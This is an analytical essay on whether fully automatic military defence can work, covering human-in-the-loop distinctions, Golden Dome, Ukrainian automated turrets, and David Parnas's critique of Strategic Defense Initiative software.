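# Whether fully automatic military defence can work

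## What fully automatic defence is and what it assumes

A fully automatic defence is a military defence in which no person makes any decision between the start of an attack and its end. Sensors find the attackers, computers choose which ones to shoot at and with what, and the weapons fire without an order or a veto from anyone. People design the system, write or train its rules, place its weapons and switch it on beforehand. Machines have done parts of this work for decades. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, counts 19 countries that operate Patriot, an American air and missile defence system with an automatic mode. Whether a whole defence could run this way, and whether its owners could rely on it alone, depends on assumptions about the enemy, the machine and the value of new ideas in battle.

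*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the American ambition for automatic defence back to the kamikaze raids of 1945 and the fear of atomic bombers that followed. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, combined radar reports from around the country's edges and showed operators which defences could reach each intruder. The operators then gave the order. In the 1980s, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, proposed to leave far more to computers. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, again raises the question of how much to leave to computers. *Sensor-to-shooter is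 a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that its manager expects more automation as a threat accelerates.

### One engagement, step by step

Some warships carry Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun first installed in 1980, to defend against anti-ship missiles. *MK 15*, the U.S. Navy's fact file on the gun, states that Phalanx performs every step of an engagement by itself.

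The radar first detects an echo, and the computer joins successive echoes into a track with a position, a speed and a heading. The system must then identify whether the track is something to shoot at. In the autonomous weapons that Work describes, software compares the target's characteristics with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacks only if there is a match. Identification can fail even when the sensors and weapons work properly. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

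Next, the system chooses a weapon. With a single gun there is nothing to choose, but a ship may have several kinds of missile and gun, and a fleet or a country has many more options. Soldiers use the term battle management for deciding which sensor and which weapon deals with which target, and when. Then the weapon fires. Finally, the system checks whether the target is still coming, which the Navy calls kill assessment, and either fires again or moves on.

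A person can stand in a different place at each of these steps.

| Step | Person approves | Person watches and can stop it | No person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator reads the radar picture and reports a contact | Computer forms the track; operator can delete it | A preset threshold separates targets from clutter |
| Identification | Operator declares the track hostile | Computer declares it hostile; operator can overrule | A target library or a trained classifier settles it |
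| Choice of weapon | Operator assigns the weapon | Computer assigns it; operator can reassign | A written or learned rule settles it |
| Firing | Weapon waits for approval | Weapon fires unless the operator stops it | Weapon fires once its conditions hold |
| Assessment | Operator orders a second shot | Computer shoots again unless the operator calls a halt | A sensor reading settles it |

The usual shorthand covers only the firing row. A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses roughly parallel terms. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous system selects and engages targets without further intervention, and is called "operator-supervised"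 if an operator can stop the engagement.

These labels describe what a weapon is allowed to do as much as what it can do. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, and the company markets it with an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*. The same hardware can belong in any column of the table, and its owners can switch it from one column to another during a war.

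A defence that nominally has a human on the loop can also be fully automatic in practice. Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, have automatic modes for raids too large for their operators to handle, and an operator can take back control. But Deveraux notes that only seconds may pass between detecting an incoming missile and hitting it, and that operators tend to accept whatever the machine shows them. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, whose author has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, adds that the remaining human role is hard to prepare for and perform.

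Deveraux also objects to the whole vocabulary of loops, because a human is always involved somewhere, and whether that human counts as "in the loop" depends on where one starts tracing the process. He is right, so the starting point must be fixed. For a fully automatic defence, the loop runs from the start of the attack to its end, but someone or something must recognise that an attack has started. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected them but could not establish their intent, and that nobody had the authority to act. If a person must first declare that an attack is under way, the defence still depends on a human decision, perhaps the most important one.

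### A reflex inside a defence, and a whole defence

Phalanx and the active protection systems on tanks are reflexes. They respond to a narrow set of targets in very little time, as part of a defence that people run. The Navy describes Phalanx as an inner layer against threats that have already got through the fleet's other defences. A tank's active protection system detects an incoming rocket or missile and tries to stop it before it hits the vehicle. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) treats such systems as established classes of weapon, alongside automatic air defences and robotic sentry guns.

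Under American policy, most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that protect crewed platforms and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at objects and not at people. A weapon with no supervising operator would not qualify for this exemption, but that would not make it illegal, because American policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The rules may soon change, since a White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

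The success of automatic reflexes does not show that a whole defence could work without people, because the two jobs differ too much. A Phalanx magazine holds 1,550 rounds, and against missiles the gun fires 4,500 a minute, so it can shoot for about 21 seconds. The crew has to decide whether to save half of those rounds for a second wave, and whether the ship should be somewhere else by then.

A whole defence has to make those decisions itself. It must move its launchers and radars before the enemy finds them, and it must ration ammunition. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes an American officer who wants launchers to count their own shots and trigger resupply. The defence must also decide how many interceptors to hold back, and from which targets. In the Red Sea, warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost about a hundred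 times as much as the drones. Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that the ships lost the overall exchange despite winning every engagement. A machine that scored each engagement separately would have recorded only successes.

The defence as a whole must also detect when the enemy has changed his method. An attacker who learns that the launchers always fire at whatever arrives first will send something cheap first. Somebody on a staffed ship may become suspicious after the second raid, but without people, the software has to detect the change.

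### The three assumptions

The anticipation assumption is that the designers, or the system's training, can provide for every enemy action that matters. An attack is listed if the system was designed or trained to meet its kind, and unlisted otherwise. In its strict form, the assumption is that no unlisted attack that matters will ever come. A weaker version is enough in practice. It requires unlisted attacks to be so rare, or do so little harm, that the automatic defence still does better than a staffed one. A reflex can still be useful if both versions are false. If Phalanx does not recognise an attack, the ship still has other weapons and a crew. A whole defence has nothing behind it to meet an unlisted attack.

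The calculation assumption is that machine calculation gives better decisions in battle than human intuition. In the strict version this holds for every decision, and in the weaker version it holds on balance, with each decision weighted by its consequences. A person cannot decide in time to fire a close-in gun, so an adequate calculation is better than a late human judgement. But a whole defence also involves slower decisions, such as whether a raid was a feint. That question may stay open for hours, so the machine's speed matters much less, and an experienced commander may judge as well as the machine or better.

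The novelty assumption is that the outcome never depends on a response that nobody put into the system. A weaker version allows that it occasionally does, but so seldom that the defence loses less by lacking such responses than it gains by being automatic. These responses usually come from improvisation, which means making up a workable response during the event with what is at hand. An automatic gun on a crewed ship does not need to improvise, because the crew can turn the ship or rig a repair. A defence with no people at all must get through the whole attack with the responses it had at the start.

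The weaker versions fit together in one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is unlisted. Let A be the automatic defence's chance of stopping an attack and S the staffed defence's chance, with a subscript L for listed attacks and U for unlisted ones. The automatic defence does better overall when

(1 − p) × (A_L − S_L) > p × (S_U − A_U)

The left side is what automation gains on listed attacks, and the right side is what it loses on unlisted ones. The calculation assumption makes the bracket on the left positive. The anticipation assumption keeps *p* small, and the novelty assumption keeps the bracket on the right small. In an invented example, the automatic defence stops 95% of listed attacks against 80% for the staffed one, but only 20% of unlisted attacks against 50%. It gains 15 percentage points on listed attacks and loses 30 on unlisted ones, so it does better overall as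 long as fewer than a third of attacks are unlisted. This condition is far easier to meet than a requirement that unlisted attacks never happen.

It is harder than it looks, first because the staffed defence also has automatic guns and computers, so the comparison is between machines alone and machines with people. The second reason is that the enemy chooses *p*. With these figures, a listed attack gets through one time in twenty and an unlisted one four times in five. An enemy who discovers this will use the unlisted attack every time he can, and *p* will rise towards one. The weak anticipation assumption therefore holds only while enemies cannot find such an attack or lack the means to mount it. Even a small *p* may be too high where a single failure would be a catastrophe, as with nuclear missiles.

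### Unpredictable choices and missing options

The common objection that an enemy is unpredictable does not by itself undermine the anticipation assumption. Suppose an attacker can come from the north or the south, and the defender can cover only one side and cannot tell which the attacker will choose. A defender who picks a side by tossing a coin will stop half the attacks on average, however the attacker chooses.

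If there is also a western approach that the designers left out, the defender never covers it. An attacker who uses it always gets through, so the guaranteed half chance of stopping an attack falls to zero. Better randomising does not help, because the defender chooses only among the approaches the designers included. The article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* makes the same distinction for combat in general, between assigning probabilities to known variables and not knowing which variables matter. Only not knowing which variables matter threatens the anticipation assumption.

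How finely to divide the list is partly a matter of judgement, but a kind of attack belongs on it only if the system has a workable response. A raid at a new hour from a new direction is still a listed attack if the usual response works against it. Broadening the descriptions doesn't prepare the system for more attacks. "Anything that flies" covers every drone ever built but provides no response to any of them.

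### Fixed rules and learned ones

Older automatic weapons follow rules that engineers wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) identifies the most urgent change as the spread of machine learning to a wider range of military operations than those bounded systems were used in. The three assumptions apply differently to rule-based and machine-learning systems.

With fixed rules, the list of attacks is a document or library that anyone with access can check for gaps. If a target is missing from the library, the weapon does nothing. The defence is faster and more consistent than the people who wrote its rules, but no better at calculating.

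A learning system gets its responses from examples or from practice in simulation. It can handle cases that fall between its examples and find combinations of moves that its designers never considered, so it relies less on the calculation and novelty assumptions. It still relies on the anticipation assumption, because somebody had to choose the examples, or build the simulator and decide what the simulated enemy could do. It also has no written list that people can check to see where its coverage ends. Given an attack outside that coverage, a learned classifier may well return a confident wrong answer, whereas a target library would return no answer. In 2021, Work warned commanders that such systems can be brittle in unexpected circumstances.

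Most of this concerns systems that stop learning before the battle. A system that kept learning during the attack could in principle add to its own list, but it would need clear feedback and a problem that stays the same long enough to learn. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* doubts that war provides either. The Pentagon's directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, but someone still has to notice the fault and correct it between attacks. During an attack, a fully automatic defence would have to find and correct the fault itself or keep operating with it.

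## The case for taking people out of the defence

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that machines must run Golden Dome's command and control with no human input because hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks leave so little time for a decision (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The officials who run the programme have been more cautious in public, but they share much of the reasoning. Attacks come faster and in larger numbers than people can handle, trained crews are scarce and get tired, and a slower defender falls behind an attacker who automates.

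### More targets than approvals

Suppose a person must approve every shot, each approval takes ten seconds, and 60 drones arrive within four minutes. One operator can approve only 24 shots in that time, so the defence doesn't fire at the other 36 drones. Two operators can approve 48, so the defence needs three to fire at every drone.

The defence needs N × t / T operators, rounded up, where N is the number of attacking drones, t the seconds per approval and T the seconds available. The attacker can raise N by sending more drones and cut T by sending faster ones. If he sends 120 drones and each approval takes ten seconds, the defence needs five operators, all busy for the whole four minutes. If each approval takes twelve seconds instead, because the radar picture is cluttered or somebody hesitates, they clear only 100 drones and 20 get through.

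Missile defence allows even less time. Golden Dome's planners want satellites that can hit a ballistic missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. According to *The AI Challenge*, by the market-analysis firm Forecast International, this leaves about three minutes to both decide and intercept. If the sensors need 60 seconds to confirm a launch and the interceptor needs 90 to reach the missile, 30 seconds remain for approval. At ten seconds per approval, one operator could approve three interceptions, so an attack with 300 missiles would need 100 operators starting at the same time.

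| Invented attack | Time left for approvals | Approvals per operator | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 drones | 4 minutes | 24 | 3 |
| 120 drones | 4 minutes | 24 | 5 |
| 120 faster drones | 2 minutes | 12 | 10 |
| 300 missiles in boost phase | 30 seconds | 3 | 100 |

Those hundred people could not work independently either. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* explains that an interceptor in low orbit stays within reach of a target on the ground for only seven to ten minutes. The set of usable interceptors therefore keeps changing. If one operator fires an interceptor at the first missile, a colleague can't use it against the second, even if no other interceptor can reach it. The choices have to be made together, and Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that there is no time for a human decision on each shot. SpaceNews'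 *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025) reports that Rob Mitrevski told a web event that AI will be critical for matching interceptors to targets in the right order. Mitrevski runs Golden Dome strategy for the contractor L3Harris, so he has an interest in the answer.

This arithmetic is a strong argument against having a person approve each shot. It is much weaker against having a person approve the response to a whole raid, because a single ten-second approval fits even into the boost-phase window. Machines would then do all the battle management, and the person would decide only whether this is an attack. Anyone who wants to remove that decision too has to argue that ten seconds is too short to judge it, so the approval adds delay but no judgement. That may well be true for 300 launches seen by satellite, but it is much less convincing for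 drones that have been in the air for hours.

### Scarce and tired crews

In the first nine months of 2026, Russia launched about 63,000 attack drones and more than 2,100 missiles at Ukraine, an average of about 230 drones a day. The totals come from the Ukrainian president, as reported in *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* by UNITED24 Media, which has links to the government. Crews must be at their posts even on nights when no attack comes.

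Keeping the three operators' consoles in the invented raid staffed around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes nine people a day, and about thirteen on the roster if each works five days a week. Twenty cities would need around 250, with no allowance for illness. Tired operators are also slower, and in the 120-drone raid two extra seconds per approval let 20 drones through.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes overworked operators who must decide quickly where to use interceptors that are always in short supply. Advocates think machines would do this more consistently, and some regard the person as the main source of error. Patrick Biltgen, a vice president at Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells AI to the Pentagon, told the SpaceNews event that "the human is the weak point in the loop". He added that some scenarios may need a "full auto mode", provided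 it is properly verified and validated.

His colleague Dan Wald made a more modest proposal, which Defense One reported from a missile-defence symposium in 2025. Wald would move people from in the loop to on the loop, with software recommending which interceptors to use, and cut the number of people needed to complete an engagement from a dozen to two. This would save most of the labour and still leave someone able to stop the system. The shortage of crews therefore justifies having few people in a defence, but it is a poor reason to remove the last two, who cost little compared with the interceptors they supervise.

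### An attacker who automates

An attacker can also gain speed by letting machines make decisions. Drones might choose new targets in flight, or a planning program might redirect the next wave as soon as it detects which launchers have fired. A defender who waited for human approval would then be responding to a situation that had already changed. Experts at an Air Force conference in September 2026 warned that the military must work out how to combat fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). On this view, a defender gains nothing by keeping stricter rules than the enemy, because the slower side loses regardless of why it is slower.

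The strength of this argument depends on where the attacker's speed comes from. A jet drone is fast because of its engine, and ballistic missiles left defenders only minutes to respond well before anyone thought of putting AI in them. In such cases the defender has the same few minutes whether or not the attacker automates. The attacker's automation matters most when the attack can change course faster than a person can follow.

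An attack of that kind also weakens the anticipation assumption. An attacker who can revise his plan every few seconds can try far more variations in a night than a human staff could. A fully automatic defence must therefore react faster and also have a response to each variation that matters.

### Golden Dome's movable setting

On 14 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, explained how it would be controlled. He said that people can approve every decision in peacetime, and that the system can take over more of their work the faster a threat develops. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme and work in the industry that would build it, agree that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time available. But they object that Guetlein's plan leaves undecided who controls the shift from people to the system. Someone must judge that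 the threat has accelerated and decide which engagements the system may then handle alone, and an enemy may learn what triggers the shift.

This is a serious gap, because a surprise attack would come in peacetime, when the slider is at human approval. The boost phase leaves 30 seconds for every decision, which is too little time for anyone to be briefed and then change the setting. People could move the slider earlier, but they would be acting on a warning that may be false. Software could move it instead, but then the defence could become fully automatic without anyone deciding so during the attack, and the enemy could study the rule that triggers the change.

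Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. A radar detection there can set off a public warning within seconds, without human involvement, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because an interceptor fired in error might destroy another country's space launch, which is far more serious than waking a city with a false siren.

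Other American officials describe automation that would not remove people entirely. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in February 2026 that more autonomy would reduce the number of people needed to run the system, and so its running costs. She described AI that sorts the data and presents options to decision-makers, who still choose, Breaking Defense reported.

Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the Army's missile and space programmes, told Defense News in March 2025 that a launcher typically has a crew of at least two or three soldiers. For Golden Dome, the Army would probably put missiles in containers or in the ground, test them remotely and send someone to check on them every couple of weeks. These cuts affect the people who tend the launchers, so a person could still approve every shot.

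Lozano's plans for the control centre come closer to fully automatic defence. The Army would first list what operators do at each terminal, then identify the data behind each decision, write a rubric for getting from the data to the decision, and finally code algorithms to apply it. At certain trigger points the software would lack the authority to decide and would have to hand the decision back to a person. If those points cover only rare and slow decisions, the defence could handle most attacks without any human decisions.

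Outsiders can't easily judge how far the hardware and software have caught up with these plans. Golden Dome's first large tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contracts awarded so far and found neither the rule that would connect sensor to shooter nor a test that would prove it.

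### Ukraine's interceptors and turrets

Ukraine has automated parts of its air defence while under attack. In June 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an interceptor drone that automates 95% of the process of bringing down a Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reported that the interceptor had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The 95% is Fedorov's own figure, from a Telegram post, and measures how much of the process is automated, not how often the interceptor succeeds.

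The remaining 5% includes the decision to attack. An operator watches the targets move in real time, picks one and gives the order, according to 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Fedorov's post. The system then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises it and homes in. By the usual definition this is a weapon with a human in the loop, despite the headlines about autonomous kills. But one click replaces several minutes of piloting, which makes t much smaller in the formula for the number of operators.

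The gun turrets around Kyiv leave less for people to do. One model, Sky Sentinel, carries a heavy machine gun. Radar points it towards a target, a camera picks the target up, and software tracks the drone's speed and path to calculate how far ahead to aim. UNITED24 Media writes that the operator "simply monitors the system". That suggests a human on the loop, as with Phalanx, but someone may still have to approve the first burst. People also choose where the turrets stand. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer and defence-industry expert, said in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that they stand close to critical infrastructure and catch drones on their final approach.

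President Volodymyr Zelensky said in early October that at least twelve automatic gun turrets were in place around Kyiv, with eight more planned for the region. A day later the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that they had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5, and that AI had "eliminated human error", according to Farrell's (2026) *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. Ihnat cited cases but gave no success rate. He and Zelensky speak for a government at war, which has a strong reason to publicise successes, though Ihnat admitted that he had doubted the turrets could hit such fast targets. He added that the turrets have only a machine gun's range and do not replace longer-range defences, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*.

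The turrets are good value if the developers' estimates are right. Each costs around $150,000, about as much as one jet-powered drone, and can fire again the next night. The developers think a city needs 10 to 30 of them, which would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. On this evidence, the advocates of automation have a good case for this job. But the job is only to react quickly at the inner edge of a wider defence. People run that defence, which also uses missiles, aircraft, electronic jamming and mobile gun crews.

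### A programmed defence and a learning one

Advocates of fully automatic defence have two designs in mind. In one, programmed defence, people write the rules beforehand and machines apply them quickly. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes military space operations that already work this way, where software executes decisions in milliseconds under rules written months earlier. Lozano's rubric would be another example if the Army removed the trigger points.

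A programmed defence depends on all three assumptions, and the people who write its rules have to get them right months before the attack. The argument from speed supports only the calculation assumption, and only for decisions in which seconds matter.

Advocates of a learning defence hope to do without the anticipation assumption, at least in the form of a list that somebody has to write. They argue that attacks differ in detail but have a good deal in common, since anything that hits a power station has to approach it first. A system trained on enough varied attacks may therefore learn these common features and respond correctly to an attack unlike any it trained on. They add that the system can practise in simulation against a program that searches for ways to beat it, and so meet tactics that no officer would have thought to list. After a real raid, they argue, engineers can retrain it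 faster than a staff can rewrite procedures and teach them to every crew.

The Pentagon has started asking industry for something of this kind. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, invited bids for software that would keep threat models up to date and uncover "predictive threat behaviors far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Peck reports that the unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two, in a form that either human analysts or automated systems can use. The request shows that the Pentagon considers the idea worth paying for, but not that any system can meet these requirements.

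A learning defence is meant to raise the earlier inequality's A_U, the automatic defence's chance of stopping an unlisted attack. If learning raises it from 20% to 45% in the invented example, the automatic defence outperforms the staffed one until three-quarters of attacks are unlisted, instead of a third. But if an enemy can make every attack an unlisted one, the learning defence must stop at least as large a share of them as a staffed defence does, and the staffed defence may be using the same learning software.

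To show this, advocates of automatic defence would have to test it on kinds of attack absent from its training, devised by people who did not help build the simulator. A high score in the simulator is not enough. Forecast International doubts that enough of the right training data for boost-phase defence exist, even in classified form. It warns that artificial data tend to fail in open domains, where the system lacks some of the relevant information.

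Forecast International also wants such a system to rate its confidence in each identification and to have backups. In the Army's plan, cases that the software has no authority to decide go back to a person. Without people, the system must have a fixed response to low confidence, either firing or holding fire, and an enemy can exploit both. He can make his missiles look strange if the system holds fire, or send strange-looking decoys until its magazines are empty if it fires. A learning defence would need a better policy than these two, and its designers would need to show that the policy works against an enemy looking for its weak points.

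Identifying a threat correctly does not guarantee a workable response. Until recently, interceptor drones brought down most of Russia's Shaheds, but when Russia began sending jet-powered drones in large numbers in late summer 2026, most of the interceptors were too slow to catch them, Farrell writes. A learning system can only combine the weapons it already has, so better software might have helped by launching earlier or from better positions, but it could not have made the interceptors faster. Ukraine needed new hardware, and by October Fedorov was reporting that a new interceptor had downed two Geran-5s heading for Kyiv in combat trials, according to KP.UA's *Федоров заявив, що створив новий дрон-перехоплювач, який уже збиває реактивні "шахеди"*.

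Automatic defence that learns from its mistakes is most plausible where attacks are frequent and each does limited damage. Ukraine's engineers get new data almost every night and can use a mistake to improve the software within days. Nobody has ever launched a mass missile attack on the United States, so Golden Dome would have no such data to learn from before its first real test.

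## The objection that software cannot be written for an unknown attack

The Strategic Defense Initiative also needed software for an unknown attack, which was one reason David Parnas resigned in June 1985 from the panel advising it on computing for battle management. Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no objection to weapons research as such. The panel paid $1,000 a day, but after its first meeting he concluded that the task was impossible (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

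Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter and published them that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). His central claim was that even if programmers somehow wrote the right program, nobody could have good grounds for believing that they had.

### Six characteristics of battle-management software

Parnas first pointed out that the software must recognise and track missiles whose flight characteristics nobody can know for certain before the battle, and distinguish them from decoys that are just as unfamiliar. Programmers need to know those characteristics to decide how the software recognises a target, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if programmers had to guess the characteristics, or if the enemy could change some of them on the day of the attack.

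The enemy will also attack the defence itself, so nobody can predict which sensors, weapons and communication links will still work. Engineers build systems that survive the loss of parts, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. An attack breaks all these conditions. If two radars fail independently, each on one day in 100, both will be down on one day in 10,000, but an enemy who needs both down will hit them on the same night.

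Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. Parnas pointed out that even a minor change to an aircraft's software goes through extensive ground tests and then flight tests that approximate battle conditions, and that faults still turn up in combat.

A missile attack might also be over in 30 minutes, which would leave no time to repair the software. Military programmers were used to fixing software in the field. The Navy flew them out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such corrections.

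The calculations also have hard deadlines, since an aiming point is useless once the missile has passed it. Engineers usually guarantee deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load and scheduling the computer's work for it in advance. Here the load depends on how many targets the enemy sends and how they behave, and the available computing power depends on what the enemy has already destroyed, so Parnas saw no way to calculate a worst case.

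Finally, the system would connect many sensors and weapons, each with its own large program, and separate teams would keep changing those programs for years after deployment. In Parnas's experience, software is harder to build when it has more parts that change independently and more connections between them.

### The premise about enemy weapons

These six points contain two arguments, one of which is about reliability. Large programs have faults that programmers find through testing and use, and this program would get neither. Parnas traced the problem to the nature of software, since a program may handle one input correctly and fail on a slightly different one. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load produces a small change in the response, so an engineer can test a few cases and trust the ones in between.

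The other argument concerns knowledge of the enemy. Fire-control software has to assume something about the weapons it will meet, and the enemy can change those weapons. If the assumption is wrong, even a program with no faults will fail. Here the anticipation assumption is a problem with the specification, which states what a program must do and is the standard people use to judge whether it is correct. The unknown targets and the unknown worst case belong to this argument. The lack of testing and repair matters to both arguments, because a realistic test requires knowing what the enemy will do, and programmers would have to repair the software to correct a wrong assumption.

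Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the dispute, suggests that the knowledge argument could be sufficient on its own. If nobody can know the specification, nobody can know whether the program meets the real need. Bowyer also notes that Parnas said in a public debate at MIT in 1985 that his argument did not depend on the program's size.

A later case shows that one of the two arguments can hold without the other. The engineer Nira Schwartz alleged that the contractor TRW had exaggerated how well its software could distinguish warheads from decoys. A team that examined the programs judged them well designed and said they worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. A Pentagon criminal investigator took a far harsher view of the technology. As Bowyer points out, even the favourable verdict depended on information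 that only the enemy could supply.

All engineers rely on assumptions, and Parnas's premise was only that an enemy could change some characteristics of an attack on the day. An attacker can alter his timing, his mix of decoys and perhaps his missiles' flight paths overnight, but he can't fit the missiles with new engines, so how much he can surprise the defender depends on what he built and hid beforehand.

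The premise also counts against staffed defences, which use the same sensors and much of the same software. In a 30-minute attack, the crew may have no time to work out what has gone wrong, so the staffed defence's advantage against unlisted attacks, S_U − A_U in the earlier inequality, may be close to zero. For an attack that short, Parnas gives a reason to distrust any missile shield, but only a weak reason to prefer one with people in it. His objection favours staffed defences mainly when an attack lasts long enough for people to notice the surprise and respond.

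### What the project's defenders answered

Anthony Ralston, another critic of the project, had said there was no foreseeable prospect of anyone writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied in *Statement on SDI*, drafted in August 1985, that no principle of computer science forbids it. Some large projects fail and others succeed, he wrote, and AT&T's telephone switching software, at close to 50 million lines, had succeeded. He added that researchers had not fully explored mathematical methods and simulation for systems too dangerous or expensive to debug in the ordinary way.

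McCarthy was right about the principle, and his telephone example refutes Ralston's claim about size. But it does little to answer the premise about enemy weapons, because telephone engineers can measure how many calls people make and when, and callers are not trying to defeat the exchange. McCarthy did say that the software requirements could be determined once the project had defined the system more fully. That would specify what the defence is supposed to do, but not what the enemy might do.

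Other defenders relied on the same example. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, argued that the public telephone network had already demonstrated most of what a missile shield's command system would need. Adams (1990), in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, contrasts this claim with a comparison by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. According to the Office, the telephone system had extensive use, a predictable environment, failures with minor consequences and stable requirements, and the missile shield would have none of these. Bell Labs' own designers told Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when they first connected it to the network, even after rigorous tests. Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that engineers could build reliable software when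 they knew all the requirements, as they did for telephones.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, gave a more ambitious reply. It proposed dividing the defence into many small battle managers. Local ones would fight with their own sensors and weapons, regional ones would pass targets from one area to the next, and a global one would set strategy. Engineers could test each part separately, and a failure in one would not bring down the rest.

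This protects well against the loss of components, and it also makes testing and independent changes easier. But if every local manager uses the same wrong model of how an enemy missile flies, they will all miss it. Parnas had made a similar point about spare parts, which protect against independent breakdowns but not against a flaw in the design they share.

Commander James Offutt, deputy director for battle management in the project's own office, conceded to the New York Times that existing programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough, but he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Simulation can expose faults and overloads. But if the simulation and the software share the same wrong assumptions about enemy missiles, the software can pass the tests and still fail in a real attack.

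Two replies address the premise about the enemy. The first came from Charles Seitz, who defended the project at MIT. He saw it as a research programme that would begin to reduce the threat from missiles, whereas Parnas judged it against President Reagan's hope of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A defence with a modest aim can be wrong about some attacks and still succeed. This lowers the standard the specification has to meet, but it gives up the promise that had made the project attractive.

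Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, argued instead that the enemy had few options. Good decoys are hard to design and expensive to test, so a country with a handful of missiles might not have any. A ballistic missile coasts after its engines stop, so a computer can predict its course accurately from a few observations. Halpern also thought a government could buy nearly faultless software if it was willing to pay for it. His argument is reasonable for a small, poor attacker, but it depends on the missile continuing to coast.

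### What AI has changed by 2026

Later developments have made McCarthy's view on reliability much more plausible. Parnas wrote in 1985 that the programs he had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines long. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

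The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on vast numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned existing tests into formal specifications and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, including inputs nobody had tried. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

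Parnas also distrusted long proofs that only their author would read. Nobody needs to read the AI's proofs, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, it therefore hardly matters if the AI writes nonsense along the way.

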